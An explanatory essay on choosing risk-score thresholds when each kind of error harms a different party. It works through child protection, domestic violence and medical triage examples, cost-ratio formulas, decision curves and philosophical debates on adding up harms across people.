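# Setting decision thresholds when each kind of error harms a different party

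## What does a decision threshold do, and who is harmed by each error?

A decision threshold is the score or probability at or above which an organisation takes an action. Hospitals, courts, police forces and child protection agencies use statistical models that give each case a risk score, a number meant to rise with the chance of a feared outcome, such as a malignant tumour or a second assault by the same partner. Somebody must decide how high the score has to be before a surgeon operates or a social worker visits a family, and that choice determines how many people will undergo an intervention they didn't need and how many will be left in danger.

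A false positive is a case where the organisation acts but the feared outcome would not have occurred. A false negative is a case where it does not act and the outcome occurs. In practice there are always some of both, because people who will come to harm often have similar records to people who will not. When a patient weighs up a test, both errors threaten the patient's own health. In child protection, the policing of domestic violence and emergency medicine, they mostly threaten different people, so whoever sets the threshold decides how harm is divided between them.

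### A thousand hotline reports

Suppose that a child protection agency receives 1,000 hotline reports, each about one child in one family. In 100 of the families the child is in real danger, meaning that serious harm will follow unless somebody steps in, and in the other 900 the child is not. The agency doesn't know which are which. A model scores every report, and the agency screens in, or investigates, those that score at or above the threshold. In fiscal year 2024, American agencies received 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

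The agency is choosing between two thresholds. Threshold B sits at a lower score than threshold A, so more families fall above it.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families investigated | 240 | 500 | +260 |
| Children in danger whom the agency reaches (true positives) | 60 | 85 | +25 |
| Needless investigations (false positives) | 180 | 415 | +235 |
| Children in danger whom the agency misses (false negatives) | 40 | 15 | −25 |
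| Families rightly left alone (true negatives) | 720 | 485 | −235 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 85% | |
| Specificity | 80% | 54% | |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 17% | |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the threshold catches, which is 60 of the 100 children at A and 85 at B. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the threshold leaves alone, which is 720 of the 900 families at A and 485 at B. Moving the threshold raises one of these figures and lowers the other. It does not change how many true cases there are, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* points out for diagnostic tests. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, observes that a trained model applied to a fixed set of cases has a single degree of freedom, the threshold. If an agency finds both A and B intolerable, no third threshold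 will let it catch 85 children with only 180 false positives, so it needs a better model or better information about families.

A parent under investigation has more reason to care about positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. At either threshold, most of the families that receive a visit have a child who was not in danger. The figure depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the feared outcome is among all the cases scored (here 10 percent). Sameni derives the relation from Bayes' rule. In words:

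positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For threshold A that gives 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18), or 25 percent. Suppose the base rate falls to 2 percent while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, an assumption that *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* accepts for most practical purposes. With the same model and threshold, the agency then finds 12 children in danger in 208 investigations, and positive predictive value drops below 6 percent. The base rate can fall even if families have not changed. In *Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response*, a paper on New Zealand's child protection agency, Mansell attributes a surge of notifications there mostly to the public's growing intolerance of abuse. Such a change in attitudes can double the number of reports an agency receives within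 a few years while the level of abuse stays the same. If the additional callers report milder concerns, the base rate falls.

Averages are a poor guide to the choice between A and B because they include the 60 children the agency already reaches at A. Moving to B reaches 25 more children and adds 235 false positives, or 9.4 for each additional child. The averages are much lower, at three needless investigations for each child reached at A and just under five at B. The figure of 9.4 is the marginal exchange rate, which is the number of extra false positives accepted for each extra true case caught when a threshold is lowered. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that a small shift in a threshold changes the outcome only for the cases lying at it. Those cases are less alarming than the ones further up the scale, so the number of false positives for each further child tends to rise as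 the threshold comes down.

Common statistical measures can be used to judge whether 9.4 is too many, but each builds in its own assumption about how much each error matters. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, treats every error as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. The agency is right about 780 families at A and 570 at B, but it would score higher still, at 900, if it shut the hotline and investigated nobody. They also found that accuracy was the most common measure in papers on such models at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is almost the same at A (0.40) and B (0.39), even though B finds 25 more children and wrongly investigates 235 more families. In *Performance evaluation of predictive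 AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the index as a way of setting thresholds because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they say is almost never right in medicine.

Choosing between A and B requires judging whether missing a child in danger is worse than 9.4 needless investigations, and someone who prefers B has to believe that it is. A person's cost ratio is the number of false positives they consider as bad as one false negative, and a formula converts this ratio into a threshold. No amount of data on past cases can supply the ratio. For this reason, Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, a philosophical paper about bail decisions, calls thresholds "value-laden".

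Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, also matters. If the model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 reports with a predicted probability of 10 percent concern a child in danger. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model can be well calibrated without ranking cases correctly, and the reverse. Poor calibration is dangerous because it shifts the effective threshold without anyone deciding to shift it. Suppose the agency investigates every report at 10 percent or above because it accepts nine needless investigations for each endangered child found at that threshold. If only 5 percent of the reports at the threshold actually concern a child in danger, the agency makes 19 needless investigations for each child found. For this reason, Long treats a miscalibrated score as equivalent to a wrongly placed threshold.

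### When the errors fall on different people

Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which one person bears the harm from both kinds of error. The ADNEX model estimates, before an operation, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant, and her doctors can use the estimate to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. She may have conservative surgery for a cancer if the threshold is too high, or advanced surgery for a benign growth if it is too low. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one performed on a cancer. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds ranging from 5 to 40 percent.

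The patient is the obvious person to settle this wide disagreement, because she will live with the result either way and can say which outcome she fears more. Flores and colleagues give prostate cancer screening as a similar case. A missed cancer may kill, a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and men differ in how they rank the two. Each patient has only one true diagnosis and so can suffer only one of the errors, but beforehand the patient faces both risks, and accepting more of one reduces the other.

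An investigation exposes the 235 families who fall between thresholds A and B to a loss, while the 25 children who gain by it belong to other families. The parents cannot consent on behalf of those children, nor can the children waive the parents' privacy. Long finds the same structure in pretrial detention, where needless detention harms the defendant and releasing someone who offends again harms members of the public. Needless detention also arguably violates a right, and Long leaves open how anyone should balance the risk of violating a right against the risk of a harm. The same problem arises when families are investigated needlessly.

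Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than their condition warrants, and under-triage means rating them as less urgent. The errors in the three fields below divide roughly as follows.

| Field | A false positive harms | Interest or right at stake | A false negative harms | Interest or right at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | Other patients, who wait longer or lose a bed (over-triage) | Timely treatment, a fair share of scarce care | The patient whose treatment comes late (under-triage) | Life and health |
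| Child protection | Parents and children in the family under investigation | Private and family life, freedom from stigma | The child left in danger | Life, safety, protection from abuse |
| Domestic violence | The person whom police treat as a likely attacker | Liberty, privacy, freedom from unwarranted policing | The victim who gets no protection | Life and bodily safety |

Scarce beds create the conflict in the medical row. If beds were unlimited, over-triage would do little harm beyond the money spent and some unnecessary tests. When the number of beds is fixed, decisions about separate patients become one decision, because giving a bed to one patient means another goes without, as Flores and colleagues observe of intensive care.

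In the domestic violence row, a single grade affects both the victim and the perpetrator. British police grade cases with a questionnaire known as DASH. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022) explain in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* that police refer high-risk cases to a panel of several agencies, which draws up a plan to keep the victim safe and manage the perpetrator's behaviour. They also report worries that predictive tools could lead to the over-policing of certain individuals and communities. Grogger (2024) describes the false negative as a victim who could have benefited from protective services but was not offered them. In Spain, where police use a system called VioGén to decide who is eligible for protection, a wrongly low score can have the same effect unless an officer raises it (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026).

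The harm from a false positive depends on the action that follows. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* judges a missed child to be the more serious error, but warns that a false alarm must not stigmatise the parents. The action there is a referral for further assessment. The same judgement would be much harder to defend if the action were taking the child away, so an agency may need several thresholds for the same score, one for each action it might take.

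### Where the parties overlap

The harms overlap more than the table suggests. A needless investigation affects the child as well as the parents, and Mansell raises the possibility that an inquiry may itself expose some children to a greater risk of violence. Devine and Parker's *State powers and private rights in child protection and safeguarding assessments* (2022) reports that 88 percent of referred families in England do not meet the legal test for protective action, a reasonable suspicion of significant harm. But 63 percent of referrals did reach a lower threshold, which entitles a child in need to support, so the 88 percent is not a false positive rate. Still, the great majority undergo an assessment that looks for abuse. Devine and Parker cite numerous small studies in which families described lasting distress afterwards, though they concede that the samples are not representative.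 The harm is real for some families, but nobody has measured how common it is.

Recent American evidence points partly the other way. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the threshold at which an investigation becomes the default with children just below it, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. In the two months after the referral, the children just above had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care, but their parents were more likely to go to jail. The health result is an average over everyone near the threshold, and the gains may have gone mainly to the minority in real danger, so it does not show that an investigation helps a child who was safe all along. But it does make it hard to assume that an investigation always harms such a child. The findings also suggest that the interests of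 parent and child can conflict within a single family.

A false positive in domestic violence work can harm another victim as well as the man whom police are watching, because it takes officers' time away from her case. Chen, Liu and Hsieh (2017), in *Measuring the unmeasurable*, built their risk model for Taipei because reports of domestic violence in Taiwan had doubled in a decade while social workers remained scarce. When staff are scarce, lowering the threshold without adding more of them spreads the same protection over more people, and some of those in the greatest danger may get less of it. Mansell makes the same argument about investigations of low-risk families in New Zealand.

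In real cases, it is also hard to count who has suffered which error. Whether a case was a false positive depends on what would have happened if nobody had acted, which nobody can observe once somebody has. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, found that 84.4 percent of the calls that officers in Greater Manchester graded as high-risk were followed by no reported violence within a year. Some of those grades were surely mistaken, but in other cases the protection may have worked, or the victim may not have called the police again. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that police data usually omit the intervention, so a case in which it succeeded looks like one that was low-risk from the start.

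The worst missed cases are easier to see than needless investigations. Mansell found that between 1994 and 2004 the main influence on New Zealand's threshold for taking a report further was a series of highly publicised deaths and serious injuries among children the system had failed to protect. Families who were investigated needlessly did not make headlines, and the agency had little information about what happened to them.

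## How does a threshold follow from the costs of errors?

A short formula turns a cost ratio into a threshold. It compares what an agency can expect to lose by acting with what it can expect to lose by holding back. Take a family whose child is in danger with probability p. If the agency leaves the family alone, it misses an endangered child with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C(FN), where C(FN) is the cost of one false negative. If it investigates, it disturbs a safe family with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(FP). Investigating is the better choice when

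p × C(FN) > (1 − p) × C(FP)

Collecting the terms in p gives p × [C(FP) + C(FN)] > C(FP), so the threshold t is

t = C(FP) ÷ [C(FP) + C(FN)]

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so their units cancel out. If R is the cost ratio, C(FN) ÷ C(FP), the formula simplifies to t = 1 ÷ (1 + R). Someone who thinks missing a child in danger is as bad as investigating a family needlessly has a ratio of 1 and should investigate from 50 percent upwards. A ratio of 5 gives a threshold of 16.7 percent, and a ratio of 10 gives 9.1 percent. The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. If danger becomes rarer, fewer families reach 9.1 percent, but someone with a ratio of 10 should still use that threshold.

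Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the threshold rule to papers that two doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published in 1975 and 1980. They note that Charles Elkan derived the same threshold for machine learning in 2001.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply the rule to a case where the two errors harm different people. American transplant services offer each donor kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Offering a kidney out of sequence may save it from being discarded but bypasses people higher on the list. Pollack and colleagues count a possible discard as twice as bad as a needless bypass. With a ratio of 2, the threshold is one third, so a kidney is offered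 out of sequence when the chance that nobody will accept it within 100 offers is above one in three. In a test that excluded the poorest-quality kidneys, their strongest model identified 66.7 percent of the hard-to-place ones and needlessly diverted 13.7 percent of the rest. Anyone who cared more about the order of the queue could lower the ratio, which would divert fewer kidneys.

### Reading a threshold backwards

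Solving the formula for the cost ratio gives R = (1 − t) ÷ t, so any threshold on a calibrated probability implies a cost ratio, even if nobody had one in mind. A threshold of 5 percent implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the common software default of 50 percent implies that the two are equally bad. Dominitz and Manski regard that default as a convention with no clear principle behind it.

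Dominitz and Manski also examined American guidance on preventing breast cancer, which recommends annual surveillance for women whose predicted five-year risk is below 1.7 percent and some form of preventive treatment for those above it. Under the simple rule, this threshold implies that a missed case is about 58 times as bad as a needless treatment. They could find no explanation of the 1.7 percent figure in the documentation, and they think it curious that the threshold does not vary with a woman's age or other illnesses. Cut-offs can also be chosen because they are easy to remember. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points to two intensive-care scores that both use a cut-off of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and argues that such round numbers expose some patients to extra risk.

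Suppose that in the hotline example the predicted probability of danger is 14 percent at threshold A and 6 percent at threshold B. An agency using A acts as if one missed child were as bad as about six needless investigations, and an agency using B acts as if the number were about 16. Someone whose ratio is 10 would do best with a threshold between the two. If only A and B are available, B is the better choice when the ratio is above 9.4, the marginal exchange rate between them.

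Staff numbers can set a threshold without any discussion of costs. Under a quota, like the fixed number of intensive-care beds that Flores and colleagues discuss, an organisation acts on the highest scores until its capacity runs out. An agency with enough staff for 240 investigations works down its ranked list and stops at threshold A. If reports double to 2,000, with the same mix of families and the same staff, the agency may run out of investigators at a probability of 20 percent. Its implied cost ratio would then drop from about six to four, even though nobody has decided that a missed child matters less.

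This is partly defensible. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) observe in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, so an overstretched agency has some reason to be more selective. But the shortage results from a budget, and whoever set the budget also set the ratio, probably without realising it.

### What the simple rule leaves out

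So far only errors have had a cost. Right decisions have costs as well, since a cancer patient may die despite a correct diagnosis, and surgery is hard on her whether or not she needed it. Wynants and colleagues give the full formula, in which C(TP) and C(TN) are the costs of a true positive and a true negative:

t = [C(FP) − C(TN)] ÷ [C(FP) + C(FN) − C(TP) − C(TN)]

They illustrate it with ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, and measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They put this harm at 95 percent for a missed cancer, 15 percent for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, 5 percent for needless surgery and zero for a benign tumour left alone. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 points (95 − 15), while needless surgery adds 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6 percent. At that threshold the model detects 98 percent of cancers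 and correctly classifies 61 percent of benign tumours. Maximising accuracy in their data would raise the threshold to 31 percent, at which the model detects 88 percent of cancers and correctly classifies 85 percent of benign tumours.

The same correction covers actions that only partly work. A miss counts against an agency only as far as acting would have averted the harm. Let H be the harm from a missed case, e the share of it that the action averts, and k the burden of the action on everyone who undergoes it. Acting is then worthwhile when p × e × H is greater than k, so

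t = k ÷ (e × H)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1 percent of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is 10 percent or more. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5 percent.

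For the child protection agency, suppose a missed case costs 50 and an investigation costs 5. The cost ratio is 10, and the simple rule gives a threshold of 9.1 percent. If investigations avert 80 percent of the harm, and families with a child in danger also bear the burden of being investigated, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5 percent. If they avert only 40 percent, it rises to 25 percent. An agency that can do little for endangered children should therefore investigate fewer families, even if the harm it fears is severe. People who argue for a low threshold by pointing to the gravity of abuse leave out how much of the harm an investigation would avert.

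Someone also has to decide whose costs to count. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) analyses a cost table, suited to lending and hiring, that has no entry for people the institution rejects, because the institution never learns how they would have done. The resulting threshold is optimal for the lender but doesn't account for the harm to creditworthy applicants who are refused loans. A child protection agency that counted only its own losses might assign a high cost to a death that reaches the newspapers and almost none to a needless investigation.

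Even with everyone's costs included, the formula assumes that scores are calibrated. A miscalibrated score shifts the effective threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, model pretrial detention, where a judge should detain anyone whose risk exceeds the cost of detention. They also assume that all violent crimes are equally costly and that detention costs the same for every defendant. They say both assumptions can be relaxed, but individual costs are hard to estimate.

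The formula also adds costs up. The total is the same whether 200 families each go through one needless investigation or 50 families each go through four. Adding them assumes, without argument, that a parent's loss and a child's loss belong on one scale and that an official may set one against the other, which is a moral claim.

### Comparing thresholds by net benefit

Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to compare models and thresholds under a stated cost ratio. Its central quantity is net benefit, the number of true positives minus the false positives at their exchange rate, per case scored:

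net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of cases. The factor t ÷ (1 − t) equals 1 ÷ R, so when R is 10, each needless investigation offsets a tenth of the benefit of finding one child. The calculations for the 1,000 hotline reports are as follows.

| Policy | Net benefit if R = 10 | Net benefit if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
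| Threshold A (60 true, 180 false positives) | 0.060 − 0.018 = 0.042 | 0.060 − 0.036 = 0.024 |
| Threshold B (85 true, 415 false positives) | 0.085 − 0.0415 = 0.0435 | 0.085 − 0.083 = 0.002 |
| Investigate everyone | 0.100 − 0.090 = 0.010 | 0.100 − 0.180 = −0.080 |
| Investigate nobody | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.042 is equivalent to finding 42 endangered children per 1,000 reports without disturbing any safe families. With a ratio of 10, B is better than A by the equivalent of one and a half children. With a ratio of 5, A is much better, and B is hardly better than closing the hotline. Moving from A to B changes what happens to 260 families, and the margin in the first column is narrow only because large gains to some of them nearly cancel the losses to others.

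A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, changing the cut-off and the exchange rate together, and plots net benefit against the threshold. Readers can then find the net benefit at their own exchange rate. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, men with a raised result on a screening test must decide whether to have a prostate biopsy. Using the model gives a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy, except at thresholds below 2 or 3 percent. Vickers and colleagues draw the curve only up to 20 percent because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. That limit is also a value judgement, but it is stated openly, so readers can dispute it. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and included one of this kind among the few that every evaluation of a medical model should report.

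*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) criticises net benefit, showing that the costs built into a decision curve may be wrong for a particular clinic when the comparison spans several thresholds. It proposes working out the costs from the clinical situation instead. A false positive can also cause harm that the exchange rate was not meant to cover. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death among neurological intensive-care patients. Its decision curve looked favourable, yet nearly 70 percent of the patients it flagged as high-risk in an outside hospital sample survived to discharge. If doctors lost hope and limited treatment because of such a score, the false positive could be fatal. The paper warns against using the threshold to trigger limits on treatment.

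### Capping one kind of error

Organisations that would rather not name a cost ratio can cap one error rate and make the other as low as the cap allows, which statisticians call Neyman–Pearson classification. If the agency decides to miss no more than 15 percent of endangered children, it must use threshold B and investigate 46 percent of safe families. If it decides to investigate no more than 20 percent of safe families, it must use threshold A and miss 40 percent of endangered children. A cap suits the language of rights better than a cost ratio does, because it guarantees one party a limit that holds however much the other would gain from relaxing it.

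Capping one party's error rate leaves the other party with whatever error rate results. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, tested the approach on records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. When they capped one error rate at 25 percent, the other came out well above that. They could hold both below 25 percent only by leaving some defendants unclassified. Their error rates count only the people who receive a classification, so they exclude the hard cases, which are left for someone else to decide. That is sensible where a human reviewer has time to look closely, but in a child protection agency without one, nobody visits the family when a report is left undecided.

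*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies automated systems that cannot defer to a person and, when in doubt, take the cautious action, such as blocking a message. The cap applies to the share of dangerous cases among those left alone, which in the hotline example is 5.3 percent at A and 3 percent at B. If the scores are calibrated, leaving alone only cases that score below 5 percent keeps this share under 5 percent. On six datasets covering harmful messages, unsafe AI behaviour and document searches, simple methods of choosing the threshold broke the cap in roughly half of the settings. A method that required statistical evidence from separate data before accepting a threshold broke it in 7.8 percent. An agency that promises a cap therefore has to test whether it holds on the agency's own cases.

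A cap doesn't avoid the cost ratio, since the threshold it produces still implies one. That ratio can change even while the cap is met. Suppose the share of endangered children among the 1,000 reports falls from 10 to 2 percent while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Threshold B still misses 15 percent of the endangered children, so the agency still meets its cap. But moving from A to B now finds five more children and adds about 256 needless investigations, or 51 for each additional child instead of 9.4. Dominitz and Manski make a related criticism of this statistical tradition, which controls how often errors occur but ignores how much harm each one does.

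### When the right threshold is uncertain

Few people can state their cost ratio with confidence, so it helps to know how much harm a wrong threshold can do. Dominitz and Manski measure this harm as regret, the welfare lost compared with the choice someone who knew the true probabilities would make. In their basic case, a treatment cures an illness completely but imposes the same burden on everyone who has it. If an untreated illness causes a loss of 1 and the treatment causes a loss of 0.2, the right threshold is 20 percent. Suppose a panel sets it at 10 percent. The patient who fares worst has a risk just above 10 percent, because the treatment causes a loss of 0.2 and averts an expected loss of only 0.1. The regret is 0.1, which is also the distance between the two thresholds. Dominitz and Manski prove that the largest regret generally equals this distance when the predictions are correct,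 so a threshold ten points too low can do as much harm in the worst case as one ten points too high.

A panel that can only place the right threshold within a range will therefore limit its worst regret by choosing the midpoint. For the 5 to 40 percent that clinicians proposed for ADNEX, that would be 22.5 percent, if surgery fitted the basic case. But one more clinician who answered 60 percent would raise the midpoint by ten percentage points, and the method ignores how many people hold each view.

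Dominitz and Manski found a larger problem when people with different stakes share one threshold. They simulated four equally large groups whose right thresholds were 90, 70, 30 and 10 percent. Even with perfect predictions, the best single threshold left a maximum regret of 0.28. Ignoring the predictions, and treating everyone in the two groups with the lower thresholds and nobody in the other two, reduced it to 0.20. Those groups differ more than most real ones, but an agency that applies one threshold to newborns and teenagers faces a milder version of the problem if a missed case is more likely to kill a newborn.

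Like the threshold, the probability is uncertain, but its uncertainty matters only where it could change the decision. Pollack and colleagues built their kidney system on this principle. The system recommends an action only if the whole range of plausible probabilities for a kidney lies on one side of the threshold, or if one of its two models makes a confident prediction and the other makes none. That left 6.5 percent of the kidneys for individual review.

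### Adding a milder response

Most decisions offer more options than acting or not acting. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a doctor who can also order a test, and derived two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. The same method applies when the middle option is a milder intervention, although that gives some protection immediately, whereas a test gathers information.

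Suppose the agency can also offer a voluntary visit from a support worker. A missed case still does a harm of 50, and an investigation still imposes a burden of 5 and averts 80 percent of that harm. A visit imposes a burden of 1 on the family and averts 40 percent. Visiting is better than doing nothing when p × 0.4 × 50 is greater than 1, or when p is above 5 percent. Investigating instead of visiting adds 4 to the burden and averts another 40 percent of the harm, so it is better when p × 0.4 × 50 is greater than 4, or when p is above 20 percent. The agency now has two thresholds, 5 percent for a visit and 20 percent for an investigation, instead of a single threshold of 12.5 percent.

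| Chance that the child is in danger | Response before | Response with visits available | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | None | None | Nobody | Nobody |
| 5% to 12.5% | None | Visit | Endangered children, who get some protection | Safe families, newly exposed to a visit |
| 12.5% to 20% | Investigation | Visit | Safe families, who escape an investigation | Endangered children, who get weaker protection |
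| Above 20% | Investigation | Investigation | Nobody | Nobody |

Total harm falls in both middle bands, but in each of them someone is worse off. Of the children in 100 families at 15 percent, 15 are in danger. Replacing investigations with visits cuts the burden on the families from 500 to 100 but raises the harm those 15 children still suffer from 150 to 450. The total drops from 650 to 550, and an agency that announced only the total would leave out that the harm to the children it exists to protect had tripled.

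The result also depends heavily on how well visits work. Parents can refuse a voluntary visit, so the 40 percent has to be an average that includes families who refuse. If visits averted 16 percent of the harm or less, the two thresholds would meet at 12.5 percent and the middle band would disappear, so a visit would not be the best response for any family.

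## May one person's loss be weighed against another's?

The cost formula weighs the losses of the 25 endangered children and the 235 safe families between thresholds A and B as if one person bore them all. Someone who endures a dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later benefits from the sacrifice, but a parent who goes through a needless investigation gets nothing when the agency discovers that a stranger's child was in danger. Philosophers who object to adding up losses across people start from this difference. They disagree about what follows from it, and some of their theories support a lower threshold than the formula does.

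### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, take a principle that makes sense for one person and apply it to a whole society. He complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", a line quoted in *Separateness of Persons*. Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that society is only separate people, so imposing a loss on one of them to benefit another is harming one person for another's sake, not a sacrifice that a larger being makes for its own good. He concluded that rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much others would benefit.

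The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds two claims in this argument, that a gain to one person never cancels a loss to another and that anyone who imposes such a loss wrongs the person who bears it. *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008) similarly divides the objection into doubts about whether losses to different people add up to a worse outcome and whether such a sum may determine what is right.

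In the hotline case, if gains and losses never cancel, the agency cannot defend either threshold by pointing to a better total. Under A, 25 children stay in danger while 235 families live undisturbed, and nobody compensates the children. Only the claim about imposing losses favours A, because it treats losses the agency imposes differently from losses it fails to prevent.

The encyclopedia also argues that Rawls and Nozick criticized too weak a version of utilitarianism, because a utilitarian need not imagine society as one giant person. A utilitarian can hold that a smaller loss is preferable to a larger one, whoever bears it, and treat the visit to the dentist as the special case in which both losses fall on the same person.

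### The case for adding

Consequentialists, who judge choices by their outcomes, reply that the person who would benefit is also a separate individual with only one life. *Separateness of Persons*, which the philosopher Richard Chappell co-wrote, argues that nobody can reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that goes against them. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts that some people may bear losses for others' benefit.

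Chappell's *Separate people have independent value* (2025) uses the objection's own premise against it, arguing that if each person matters independently, each additional victim should make an outcome worse. Threshold A misses 40 endangered children and B misses 15. An official who thought this made no difference because no single child suffers 40 times over would have stopped caring about the other children after the first. The argument is convincing against Chappell's main target, the view that only the position of the worst-off person matters. It has less force against philosophers who count numbers in some cases but not in others.

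The cost formula adds up losses across people without restriction, which philosophers call full aggregation, and with a cost ratio of 10 it favours B. In *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2018) argues that an official who chooses B should still regret each needless investigation for that family's own sake, because the family's loss remains even when it is outweighed. Chappell quotes an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who says that the separateness of persons concerns what we ought to do, not our attitudes. Lazar is right that regret doesn't move a threshold, but it could still change how an agency treats a family once the investigation has found nothing, for instance by giving the agency a reason to apologise or to close the file quickly.

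### Do the numbers count at all?

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) raises the most radical doubt. Six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the five should have it, other things being equal. Taurek imagines telling David, who in one version owns the drug, that five deaths are worse than one, and thinks David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. Taurek argues similarly that many minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. According to *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Taurek thought the best way to show equal concern was to give each person an equal chance of survival, for example by tossing a coin.

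If Taurek is right, the marginal exchange rate of 9.4 has no moral significance in itself. The agency might as well toss a coin to choose between A and B, which would give each of the 25 children an even chance of rescue and each of the 235 families an even chance of being left alone.

But Taurek's argument relies heavily on what the owner of a drug may do with it. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek reasons that the second stranger may save their own arm, and that nobody else can therefore have a duty to save the life instead. Parfit questions this inference, since a third party might have a duty that the person with the arm at stake does not. A child protection agency is such a third party. Taurek also concedes that an army doctor who would rather save a foreign friend must still give the army's drug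 to five soldiers. An agency that holds its powers on behalf of the public is in much the same position.

Ignoring numbers also makes it hard to say why one model is better than another. Suppose a new model finds 85 endangered children instead of 60 with the same number of investigations, but misses a few whom the old model would have found. Taurek could not prefer the new model just because it finds more children. A follower of Taurek could say that, before anyone knows which children are in danger, each of them has a better chance of being found with the new model. That answer is sensible, but it still relies on the numbers, now as probabilities.

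### Counting only losses of similar size

Full aggregation is hardest to accept when the losses differ greatly in size. In an example from Thomas Scanlon, which *Separateness of Persons* retells, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. To spare him an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt a football match that very many people are enjoying. Intuitively, the station should help Jones no matter how many people are watching.

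Numbers do seem to matter when the losses are closer in severity. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, combines the two judgements in a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, a form of limited aggregation. A person's claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side, and one should satisfy the greatest sum of the claims that count. Under this principle, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey in which 63.9 percent of 532 respondents gave both of these answers. Only 4.1 percent thought that enough paraplegias and enough headaches could each outweigh the death. Most of the people invited were philosophers or philosophy students, so the survey is weak evidence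 of what the public thinks.

Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough by imagining someone who cares about their own interests as much as morality allows. If that person could permissibly put their own claim ahead of a stranger's, the claim counts. People may use their own resources to save themselves from paraplegia, even if a stranger dies as a result, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

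A parent who could save a stranger's child from death by letting a social worker look round the house for an afternoon would be wrong to refuse. By Voorhoeve's test, then, a brief needless investigation does not count against a child's life, and neither do 235 of them, so B is better than A. The same reasoning applies below B. Investigating all 1,000 families would find the last 15 endangered children but would also add 485 needless investigations, or about 32 for each child. Someone who added up the losses with a cost ratio of 10 would reject that exchange, but someone who followed Voorhoeve's principle would have to accept it, as long as every investigation was mild and the missed children faced death.

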